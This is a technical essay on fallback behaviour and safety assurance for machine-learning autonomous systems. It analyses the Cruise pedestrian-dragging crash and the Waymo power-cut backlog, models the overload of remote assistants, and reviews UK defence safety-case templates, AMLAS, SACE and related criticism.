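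### Cruise and the minimal risk condition

A driverless car needs a fallback that works with nobody on board. Developers and regulators call the intended result a "minimal risk condition", which usually means the car has stopped in a stable position. Arizona's 2018 rules described it as a "reasonably safe state" after a failure of the automated driving system. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the name can mislead, because the remaining risk does not have to be the smallest possible.

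Cruise's recall notice, published by NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator, explains that software decided whether the company's robotaxis pulled over or stayed where they were after a collision. The decision depended on who else was involved, where on the car the impact occurred, and how severe it appeared to be.

On 2 October 2023, a woman in San Francisco entered a crosswalk against the signal. A Cruise robotaxi accelerated towards her while she was in its lane, because its learned prediction function predicted that she would be clear by the time it arrived. She left the lane, but other traffic blocked her way and she stopped in front of a Nissan with a human driver. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the Cruise software had calculated paths for both that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility.

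The Nissan threw the woman into the robotaxi's lane, and the robotaxi's software tracked her only intermittently. She entered the lane 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. Braking at that moment would have avoided the collision, but the software sent its braking command about half a second later. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), ran over her and stopped.

The car stayed still for about a twentieth of a second. Its software then started to pull it over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with severe injuries.

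Exponent, an engineering consultancy, analysed the crash for Cruise's investigation. Carrier Management (2024) reports that the car continued because its software misjudged the woman's location, the point of impact on the car, and the car's own position. It registered a side impact, for which pulling over might have been reasonable. Pulling over also offered little benefit, because the car was already in the lane beside the kerb, as Fox Business reported in *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

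The car had information that could have corrected these errors. Its body partly blocked its laser sensors' view, but a camera on its left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. Exponent found no broken sensor or software fault, so the fallback apparently worked as designed but relied on a wrong description of the crash.

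A simpler check limited the harm. The woman's body resisted the car's movement, which made a wheel spin. The software had not identified the cause of the resistance, but it registered the abnormal motion and slowed the car to a stop. Without this check, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres).

### When moving is riskier than waiting

Stopping in a traffic lane is also risky, so pulling over is often sensible. In a hypothetical case, a stopped car has a 0.1% chance of being hit by another vehicle in a way that causes a serious injury, while moving the car always seriously injures anyone trapped underneath but is otherwise harmless. Pulling over is then safer only if the chance that someone is trapped is below 0.1%. Software that has just lost track of a pedestrian and hit something probably can't justify that much confidence that nobody is trapped.

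Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. This rate helps estimate the risk across a fleet, but it does not justify the pull-over, because the software decides to pull over after a collision, when the chance that someone is under the car is much higher than during ordinary driving.

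Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. They saw video of the woman on the bonnet and heard the bumps, but the car was already pulling over. If it had stayed still for a few more seconds, they could have connected before it moved, although they would have needed time to understand the scene and respond. Koopman recommends that cars wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision. He suggests that earlier criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move out of the way quickly.

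Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA warned that further movement after a crash can increase the risk of injury.

The company's human response was also poor. The remote team described the event as a "minor collision", and Cruise took two hours after the crash to raise it to the most serious category. A report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. Staff who briefed officials that day played or tried to play the full video, but internet problems interrupted most of the showings. The staff did not mention the dragging aloud in those meetings.

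After the crash, Cruise kept its driverless fleet running until California suspended its permit on 24 October. Under the UK's JSP 936, a military system would have had to leave service pending a review. Cruise's chief executive described the crash as an extremely rare event. Even if that was true, every other car in the fleet still had the same pull-over logic.

Cruise and its parent company, General Motors, commissioned the legal report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which did not assess the safety of the cars or interview the regulators. Koopman advises readers to assume that both the legal and the technical report present Cruise as favourably as possible. Even so, the timings in the reports show that the car began to pull over before remote staff could have prevented it.

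### Waymo cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns, but may also ask remote staff to confirm their choice. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but many requests arrived close together and formed a backlog, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

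Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes Waymo's human backups as "fleet response" agents who respond to requests from the driving software. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that self-driving cars generally stop and request remote assistance when they cannot determine what to do. He saw no apparent software failure in the cars and blamed an "operational management failure". This distinction seems right, because pausing for confirmation at a dark junction is a sensible precaution for one car but can block traffic across a city when hundreds do it at once.

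Waymo eventually paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to depots in waves. A spokesperson told Fortune that most active trips had finished before the cars pulled over or returned.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile networks also failed and warns that cars stalled in a natural disaster could obstruct the emergency response. Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog and does not mention lost connections, so it is unclear how much the network failures contributed. This is a problem for any system that relies on human backups, because one event can increase the need for help and also make it harder to provide.

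### How one event can overload the assistants

Waymo's account does not give the number of requests, the number of assistants or the length of the delays. An illustrative calculation shows how quickly a backlog can form. The average number of assistants at work is:

assistants busy = cars × requests per car per hour × hours per request

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and each request takes an assistant 30 seconds. If each car makes one request every five hours, the fleet makes 200 requests an hour, which occupy about 1.7 assistants on average. If a power cut increases the rate to one request per car every ten minutes, the fleet makes 6,000 requests an hour, which occupy 50 assistants.

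Ten assistants would seem to be enough for a company on an ordinary day, because if cars requested help independently, the chance that more than ten needed it at the same moment would be less than two in a million. But a power cut affects many cars together, so a calculation that assumes independent requests is of little use for predicting how many will need help during one.

The backlog would stop most of the fleet. Suppose that the cars drive for ten minutes on average between requests and stand still until someone answers. If the power cut continues, the fleet settles into roughly the following pattern after about half an hour, ignoring random bunching:

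| Assistants on duty | Cars driving | Cars stopped | Average wait for an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 900 | 90 minutes |
| 10 | 200 | 800 | 40 minutes |
| 25 | 500 | 500 | 10 minutes |
| 50 | 950 | 50 | Close to zero |

Ten assistants can answer 20 requests a minute, enough for only 200 moving cars. Halving the time spent on each request would help about as much as doubling the staff, but hurried assistants might approve a dangerous move.

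The order in which remote assistants answer the cars also matters. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. If six cars are stopped in a line, answering the last one first achieves nothing because the cars ahead still block it. The commentary argues that such a jam may be difficult to clear when remote assistance treats each car as independent.

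### Fewer requests and fewer checks

Waymo's main technical change was to give its cars more information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. The company said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during early deployment and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and keep updating its training for first responders.

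Telling the cars that a district has lost power is a sensible way to reduce the load, because it can replace thousands of nearly identical confirmations. However, the change removes some human checks in unusual conditions. For example, police officers directed traffic at some junctions during the power cut, and a car that crossed decisively could misread an officer's signal. Waymo's account includes no test results showing how the new behaviour balances delays against mistakes.

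Missy Cummings, who directs a research centre at George Mason University, told Insurance Journal that the incident showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance. A useful rule would require companies to show how their assistance works when most of the fleet needs it at once.

### What carries over to defence

The overload calculation also applies to military operators who supervise several machines. An operator responsible for 20 drones that each need 30 seconds of attention every half hour is busy about a third of the time. If smoke over the area makes each drone request help every five minutes, the work requires two operators. A test with one drone, or with 20 drones that have unrelated problems, would not reveal this overload.

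A military drone could fail in a similar way to the Cruise car. After an impact, it might automatically return to base even though its software has misidentified the broken part. If it has lost part of a wing, a long flight home could be more dangerous than landing immediately in an empty field. Designers should therefore test the fallback with both correct and incorrect information about the event.

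Stopping is usually a safer fallback for a road car than for a military vehicle. A road car can generally stop and expect help, and emergency responders reached the Cruise car within about eight minutes. A military vehicle may have to wait much longer with its crew or cargo exposed, and recovering it may endanger other people.

None of the three road cases involved an adversary, so they can only suggest how someone might exploit an automatic stop. Suppose ten driverless supply trucks are programmed to halt and signal an operator for help when the road looks unfamiliar. An enemy who discovers that a sheet of reflective foil triggers this response could place foil at a narrow point in the road, stopping the first truck and trapping the nine behind it. If the enemy also jammed the communications link, the operator could not release them.

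If the trucks were programmed to continue after a minute without an answer, the enemy could jam the link for that minute and let them drive into a mined section of road. Reversing the way they came might be safer in some places, but would fail if the last truck was also blocked. The developers would have to test each response against someone who knows how it works.

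## The UK defence safety-case templates for monitored learned systems

In British defence, a team that has chosen a monitor and a fallback still has to show in a safety case that the combination is safe enough to use. Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, commissioned the consultancy Adelard to write safety-case templates for autonomous systems that use machine learning. The final version, by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), covers safety requirements, hazard analysis, a monitor, a learned sensor and later changes to the system. Its main example is a road vehicle with a camera that recognises objects.

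Users adapt the structure of the templates and do most of the thinking themselves, unlike with a template for a will, where a lawyer has already done it. Adelard held two workshops at which people from the ministry, Dstl, the United States and Germany looked for reasons to doubt the arguments.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system, such as "the monitor flags at least 95% of the classifier's dangerous errors". Evidence is factual material, such as a test result, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. A claim that the team asserts without justification is an assumption. Nobody can test "the drone is adequately safe" directly, so the team breaks it into narrower claims until evidence can support or refute each one.

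The notation allows five kinds of step. A team can divide a claim into parts, make a vague term precise, calculate or prove a value, attach evidence directly, or replace a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing. Every step needs a side claim that explains why it is valid. For example, if a team tests the reconnaissance drone's classifier in a simulator and then makes a claim about real flights, it needs the side claim that simulated and real images affect the classifier in the same way. Bloomfield and colleagues often leave side claims out of their diagrams to save space, but a real safety case has to state and justify them.

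Defeaters come in two forms. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of the claim, such as a flight log in which the monitor missed 12% of the errors. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim that may still be true, such as the discovery that all the test images were taken in summer. The team can respond to a defeater with more evidence, a simpler design, a narrower claim or a different argument. Bloomfield and colleagues describe calculating the remaining doubt as a research topic, so in many cases the final verdict will be a judgement that confidence is "adequate".

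### The environmental, health and behaviour guards

A monitor is feasible only if engineers can define an operating region that is both safe and useful, in terms that are easier to check than the learned function. The system must also be able to detect when it leaves that region and respond. The monitor template divides detection among three guards.

The environmental guard checks whether the surroundings match the conditions in which the learned function works. Large differences are easy to measure. For example, a photocell can detect that it is too dark for a drone to fly. Subtle differences require several measurements or a score of how unfamiliar an image is, like the scores researchers tested on TaxiNet. The guard must also finish within a time limit, because a warning about an image from ten seconds ago may be useless.

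The health guard checks for signs that the learned function may be unreliable. One method makes small random changes to an image, mainly to the features that most affect the output, and counts how often the label stays the same. If only 62 of 100 altered copies are still labelled "military truck", the label is fragile. But a combine harvester could be mislabelled "military truck" in all 100 copies. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore consider this method unsuitable as an environmental guard.

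The behaviour guard compares inputs and outputs with known limits. On the drone, it could reject a "truck" that is two metres long or that changes into a car and back within a second. Over a longer period, it could detect that 40% of labels are "military truck" in an area where 3% is normal, perhaps because the enemy has changed its tactics since the model was trained. However, a small change in the image can switch the label from one permitted value to another, which the guard does not detect because both labels are within the limits.

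In Adelard's example, the guards contain no machine learning, because they need more assurance than the classifier and a learned guard may be impossible to verify. This rule is sensible but hard to follow when the guards must detect subtle differences. One detection method in the template trains the classifier itself to produce a confidence value. That value is not a probability, so engineers must find a safe threshold by testing and repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

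When a guard signals, conventional software carries out a recovery action. The template's examples are correcting the course, continuing with reduced speed or capability, halting temporarily in a safe state, and aborting. The reconnaissance drone might stop labelling after one suspicious image and return to base if its camera fails.

### The claim that the guards are enough together

All the guards can work as designed and still miss an error. On a clear day, the harvester passes the photocell check, keeps its label when the image changes slightly, and is about the right size for a truck. The template therefore includes a side claim that the combination of guards is sufficient. The team supports this claim by modelling and analysing the guards, and then has to answer doubts about whether this model of the guards is valid and detailed enough.

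The workshops produced a list of defeaters for the whole monitor design. These are the main ones:

| Reason for doubt | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| The guard and the sensor share a weakness, such as dependence on the same satellite signal | Use different kinds of input and separate computers, or allow for a justified level of dependence |
| The system leaves its permitted conditions without detecting it | Define the limits precisely, test them and restrict where the system operates |
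| A guard takes too long | Simplify it, and alert the operator when it is struggling to keep up |
| An oversensitive guard causes unsafe behaviour, or an insensitive one allows it | Analyse false alarms against misses for the whole system, and simulate it early |
| Nobody has properly validated a confidence measure | Commission an independent review |
| Nobody can fully verify a learned guard | Use only verifiable algorithms, or argue from measured reliability instead of correctness |
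| Tests show that a guard misses some events | Improve it, or test more to find its limits |
| The simulated surroundings are not realistic enough | Improve the model and have others review it |

Further tests help only with events that someone thought to test. Restricting where the drone flies or what its output can trigger is a stronger answer because it also limits the harm from other events.

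Bloomfield and colleagues leave the human role and a model of what an adversary might do out of the monitor template, although they call both important. They do note that an attacker could deliberately push the system into a degraded state. The omitted human role includes taking over from a failed monitor and serving as one of the guards. A military project will usually need to cover both the adversary and the human role, so its team has to write those parts of the safety case themselves.

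### A short safety case for the reconnaissance drone

Suppose the drone sends the positions of military trucks to an artillery unit. A dangerous failure occurs when the classifier labels a civilian vehicle as a military truck. If the monitor flags the label, the drone withholds the position until an analyst examines the video and approves the label, so a lost link or a slow reply cannot release the position. The fallback fails when the analyst approves a wrong label.

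The top claim is that, inside the operational design domain (ODD), the drone sends the artillery unit the position of a civilian vehicle no more than 0.000145 times per flying hour. With invented evidence, the argument might be:

| Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier fails dangerously at most 0.001 times an hour | 3,000 flying hours without a dangerous failure | The flights covered only two regions |
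| The monitor misses at most 5% of those failures | It flagged all of 59 staged failures | The engineers who built the monitor chose the failures |
| The analyst approves at most 10% of the wrong labels that the monitor flags | Analysts rejected all of 29 wrong labels in exercises | The analysts were rested and expected a test |
| Side claim: these figures still apply when the three parts work together | Analysis of shared inputs, software and conditions | Haze may affect all three |

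The unsafe rate follows from the first three claims:

unsafe rate = failure rate × [miss rate + (1 − miss rate) × fallback failure rate]

0.001 × [0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10] = 0.000145 an hour

That is one unsafe event in about 6,900 flying hours, compared with one in 1,000 hours without the monitor and fallback. Effort is better spent on improving the analyst than the monitor, because a perfect analyst would reduce the rate to 0.00005 per flying hour and a perfect monitor only to 0.0001. The analyst's failure rate is also the hardest figure to justify, given how crews performed in the Patriot and Watchkeeper accidents.

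### Why the team has to argue for independence

If shared causes raise the monitor's miss rate from 5% to 50%, the unsafe rate becomes:

0.001 × [0.50 + 0.50 × 0.10] = 0.00055 an hour

This is nearly four times the original figure, or one unsafe event in about 1,800 hours, even though the classifier and the fallback are no worse than before. If the same poor picture also makes the analyst approve 40% of the flagged errors, the rate rises to 0.0007, which removes most of the benefit.

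The formula is correct even without independence if the 5% is the share of the classifier's real failures that the monitor misses. But engineers usually measure a monitor on a separate set of test images, and must then show that the result also holds for images the classifier gets wrong. Suppose the team tested the monitor on failures caused by fog or mud, of which it misses 5%, but not on failures caused by unfamiliar vehicles, of which it misses 95%. If each group accounts for half of the real failures, the overall miss rate is 50%.

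In a similar example from the templates, five independent sensors each have precision and recall of 0.9, and a majority vote raises both to 0.991. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, rain makes the sensors err in inconsistent ways, so the system will probably detect the disagreement. But they warn that if an object is missing from all the training data, the sensors may all fail to identify it and agree on the wrong answer. For instance, if 5% of the objects are of a kind that all five sensors miss, recall falls to about 94%, however many sensors the designers add.

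To argue that the classifier, monitor and analyst are independent, the team first traces what they share, including the camera, the computer, the satellite signal, the training data and the weather. The team then tests the monitor on errors the classifier has made, and the analyst on errors that got past the classifier in poor conditions. The team should account for any remaining dependence by using a higher miss rate in the calculation.

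### The number of tests needed

With no failures in n independent trials, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n. To claim that a monitor misses fewer than 1 failure in 1,000, the team needs about 3,000 trials without a miss. More exactly, a monitor with a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 has a probability of 0.999ⁿ of passing n trials without a miss, which falls below 5% at 2,995 trials. If the monitor misses once, the team needs about 4,740 trials in total for the same claim.

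Each trial has to be a dangerous failure of the classifier, because the claim is about the share of those failures that the monitor catches. At 0.001 failures an hour, collecting 3,000 of them naturally would take about three million flying hours. Even the 59 failures needed for the 5% claim would take 59,000 hours. The team therefore has to stage failures on a range, create them in a simulator, or search stored video for images that the classifier gets wrong.

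The trials must also be independent. Suppose the 3,000 images come from 60 flights, and the frames from each flight are so similar that the monitor flags either all of that flight's frames or none. The team then has only 60 trials, which support a miss rate of about 5%.

Dividing the claim into parts requires much less testing. To demonstrate the drone's unsafe rate of 0.000145 an hour directly, the team would have to fly about 20,700 hours without an unsafe event. Dividing the claim reduces this to 3,000 hours and 88 staged tests, but the argument then depends on the side claim about independence. It also gives less confidence overall. Each of the three figures has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the team can guarantee only 85% confidence that all three are right.

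The weakest part of the claim is that the test images are representative, because nobody can compare them with events that nobody has foreseen. By contrast, statisticians can calculate how many trials the team needs, and engineers can check whether two images come from the same flight. Suppose 1% of the classifier's failures in use involve objects that the testers never imagined, and the monitor misses half of these. If it misses 1 in 1,000 of the others, its overall miss rate is about 0.6%, six times the claimed limit. Another 3,000 trials with familiar kinds of failure would not reveal the problem.

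The team can rely less on that word by narrowing the claim, for example to the vehicles and seasons it tested. It can also limit the consequences of a miss, for example by requiring an analyst to approve every position, whether or not the monitor flags it.

### Deriving monitoring requirements from the safety case

A safety case rests on predictions, so some of its claims may turn out to be wrong, or become wrong, after the system enters service. In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) decide what to monitor by considering what foreseeable event in use could defeat each claim, assumption or piece of evidence in the argument. For each such event, they specify something to monitor, a criterion for judging it and a trigger for action.

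Their example is a self-driving car's object detector. One claim is that the test vehicle sufficiently represents the cars on the road. A new sensor or processor could make that false, so a notice of any such change is a trigger. Other triggers are software of an unapproved version and more than six months without calibrating the camera. The same procedure might give the following requirements for the drone:

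| Claim or assumption | What would undermine it | Monitor and trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The test images resemble those in use | New terrain, seasons or vehicles | Compare brightness and ground colour on each flight with the test images; report values outside their range |
| The monitor misses at most 5% of dangerous failures | Wrong labels that it did not flag | Analysts review a sample of recorded video; report a rate above 5% |
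| The classifier is the version that the team tested | An update or an installation error | Check the version before take-off; refuse any unapproved one |
| Analysts reject 90% of flagged errors | Loss of skill or higher workload | Hold monthly unannounced exercises; report a score below 90% |

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy count procedures such as maintenance records as run-time monitors, so many of their monitors work over weeks and cannot stop the shot that reveals the problem. The method covers only foreseeable events, but some of the resulting monitors can respond to unforeseen causes. For example, if analysts review the video, they will count more wrong labels when the classifier misreads carnival floats, even if nobody foresaw that error.

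Triggers also need enough data to distinguish a real change from random variation. In the car example, a trigger is a rate of missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles that exceeds the rate in testing by 10%. If the test rate was 20 misses, random variation alone would produce more than 22 in about 28% of 1,000-mile periods. Over 100,000 miles across a fleet, a 10% excess would almost never occur by chance, but a military unit with six drones may take too long to collect that much data.

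When a trigger occurs, the operator assesses which parts of the safety case it affects. The team must then either rebut the challenge or act, for example by lowering the speed limit, excluding an environment or grounding the fleet. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy allow the rebuttal that the event was isolated and happened in unusual conditions that are unlikely to recur. Teams should use this rebuttal sparingly, because most unexpected events appear to fit this description. Cruise's chief executive made a similar argument after the 2023 dragging accident.

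### AMLAS and the assurance of the learned component

Adelard's templates cover the development of a learned sensor only in outline. A more detailed method is AMLAS, which the University of York published as Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. A later account, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describes its six stages:

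1. Define the component's role and the context in which it must be safe.
2. Translate the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model.
3. Justify the training, validation and test data.
4. Justify how the developers chose and trained the model.
5. Verify the model on inputs that were not in the training data.
6. Check that it still meets the system's requirements once installed.

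Each stage produces evidence and has a pattern for part of the safety argument. For the drone, "do not direct fire at civilian vehicles" might become a limit on how often the model labels a lorry as a military truck at each distance and height. Evidence from the data stage would then have to show that the images include enough lorries at those distances.

AMLAS focuses on models trained on labelled examples before entering service. It would suit the drone's classifier better than the wingman's network, which learned from rewards. It also concentrates on one component, so a good AMLAS safety case for the classifier does not show that the drone has a safe fallback.

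### SACE and operation outside the intended domain

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), a companion method from York, covers the whole system. It divides the top-level argument into a claim about safety inside the intended operating context and another about safety outside it. The July 2026 version mainly changed the guidance on verification.

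For operation outside the domain, SACE first requires the team to show that the system can recognise the boundary. The team considers four cases: approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside and re-entering. In each case, recognition may be wrong, come too early or too late, or last too long or too short a time. Exact recognition is impossible, so designers use margins and indirect measurements. A drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 km/h might use a limit of 12 km/h. To stop it switching rapidly between modes near the limit, designers can make it treat itself as outside the domain for a minimum period.

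The team then defines a "minimum risk strategy" for when the system is outside its domain. Returning to the domain is often best, but a vehicle cannot leave a storm that covers the whole region. SACE describes a drone that severe weather has blown out to sea, where it has lost contact with its base and landing may no longer be appropriate. Its fallback therefore has to account for its new surroundings. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that a team can analyse only the features of the outside environment that it can imagine.

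SACE deals with human takeover, which Adelard's monitor template leaves out. The guidance cites experiments in which drivers needed around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over. It also covers loss of skill, unclear authority and operators who override a system that is behaving safely, as happened in the 2018 Watchkeeper accident. For the drone, these points would become defeaters of the claim that the analyst stops 90% of flagged errors. SACE covers only pre-deployment work on single systems, so a project that uses a drone swarm or needs to plan in-service monitoring has to add other methods.

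### The objective on unfamiliar inputs

The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network, publishes objectives that do not depend on any particular safety-case structure. The most relevant, ARC1-2, reads "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated." Others require the system to tolerate failed sensors, internal faults, attacks and wrong outputs.

"Tolerated" means the system must detect the unfamiliar input and respond safely. The simplest detector stores the lowest and highest value of each feature in the development data and flags anything outside those ranges. It is easy to build, but the ranges can include large regions where there is no development data. Suppose the data include bright images of sand and dark images of forest, but no dark images of sand. The detector would not flag a photograph of sand at dusk, because its brightness and colour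 both fall within the ranges.

Possible responses include using the last good value, taking a value from another sensor, or declaring the output invalid. The club also suggests replacing the input with the closest one consistent with the development data. That could work for a temperature reading slightly outside the range. For the harvester, the closest familiar image might be a military truck, so the replacement would hide the problem.

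ARC1-2 also has a narrower focus than its wording suggests. It focuses on inputs that are unfamiliar because someone used the system outside its intended domain. The club has separate objectives about training data for inputs that are unfamiliar because the data did not cover the domain well enough, such as the harvester on a clear day. A project should therefore not assume that a good answer to ARC1-2 covers surprises inside the ODD.

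*Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), the Safety Critical Systems Club's fourth edition, has the same stated aim and scope as version 3, published in 2022. In May 2026, the club's *Safety of AI / Autonomous Systems Working Group* page still presented version 3. Projects should name the edition they follow, since the club has reworded ARC1-2 before. In 2022 it replaced a reference to "training, test and verification data" that did not suit systems that learn by reward. The club also acknowledged in the 2022 edition that the objectives were not yet "proven through use".

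### Applications and criticism in 2025 and 2026

Paterson and colleagues, who developed AMLAS, report that organisations have applied it in healthcare, automotive and aerospace projects and that it has supported guidance for defence. Their account shows that engineers can use the method, but not that systems with an AMLAS safety case have fewer accidents.

*Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (Murali, 2026), from Thales UK, proposes aligning the assurance of learned camera functions with AMLAS. The requirements would become stricter as the human role moves from in the loop to on the loop and beyond. The framework also includes health monitoring, fault-tolerant operation and separate analyses of malfunctions and unsuitable surroundings. Separating these analyses is useful at sea, where glare can mislead a camera that has no fault.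 The conference outline reports no test results, so it is evidence of industrial interest but not of effectiveness.

Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025), in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, argue that AMLAS is not yet suited to the highest levels of assurance. They want to combine IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, with a 2024 technical report on AI. The evidence they require depends on the level of risk, whether the AI can make decisions automatically, and how far existing standards can cover the technology. They still want a safety case, and intend their method to produce evidence for it.

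Numerical targets would make weak arguments easier to spot. For a function in continuous use, the least demanding safety level in IEC 61508 requires fewer than 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour, and the invented drone's rate of 0.000145 is 14.5 times that limit. But a team would still need representative failures to show that it had met a target. Barker and colleagues' collision-avoidance example is also only an illustration.

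Adelard, the consultancy behind the defence templates, has since written *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) for Britain's nuclear regulator. In it, Adelard recommends analysing the whole system, including its operators, before focusing on the AI component. It expects that people may have to act as "intelligent supervisors" who diagnose the AI's faults as they emerge. This gives people a much larger part in the safety argument than the 2021 monitor template does, so the argument needs evidence that they can do the job. Adelard also considers it infeasible in most cases to assure a system that keeps learning in operation, because the team would have to show that every possible change is safe.

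### The objection that safety cases invite confirmation bias

Critics object that a team assigned to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed the hazard analysis method used for the wingman, has argued that engineers should instead try to show that a system is unsafe.

In 2006, an RAF Nimrod, a conventionally engineered surveillance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk.

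Defeaters partly answer this objection, because they make the search for contrary evidence part of the method. Bloomfield and colleagues list personal bias as a possible source of doubt, and suggest writing a counter-case that tries to refute the claim. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's challenges serve a similar purpose. But the team that wants approval may also choose the defeaters and decide when it has answered them. Bloomfield and colleagues say that how to find defeaters systematically is an open research problem, and their study does not cover methods for reducing bias.

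Independent review can help if the reviewers have time, expertise and access to the raw data. The Nimrod project's independent adviser endorsed the safety case without properly checking it. The drone project would do better to have a separate group write its own defeaters before reading the project's answers, and to let that group choose some of the test images. Managers could also plant ten known errors in a copy of the safety case. If the reviewers found only six, they would probably miss a substantial share of the real errors too, especially those that nobody on either team had thought of.
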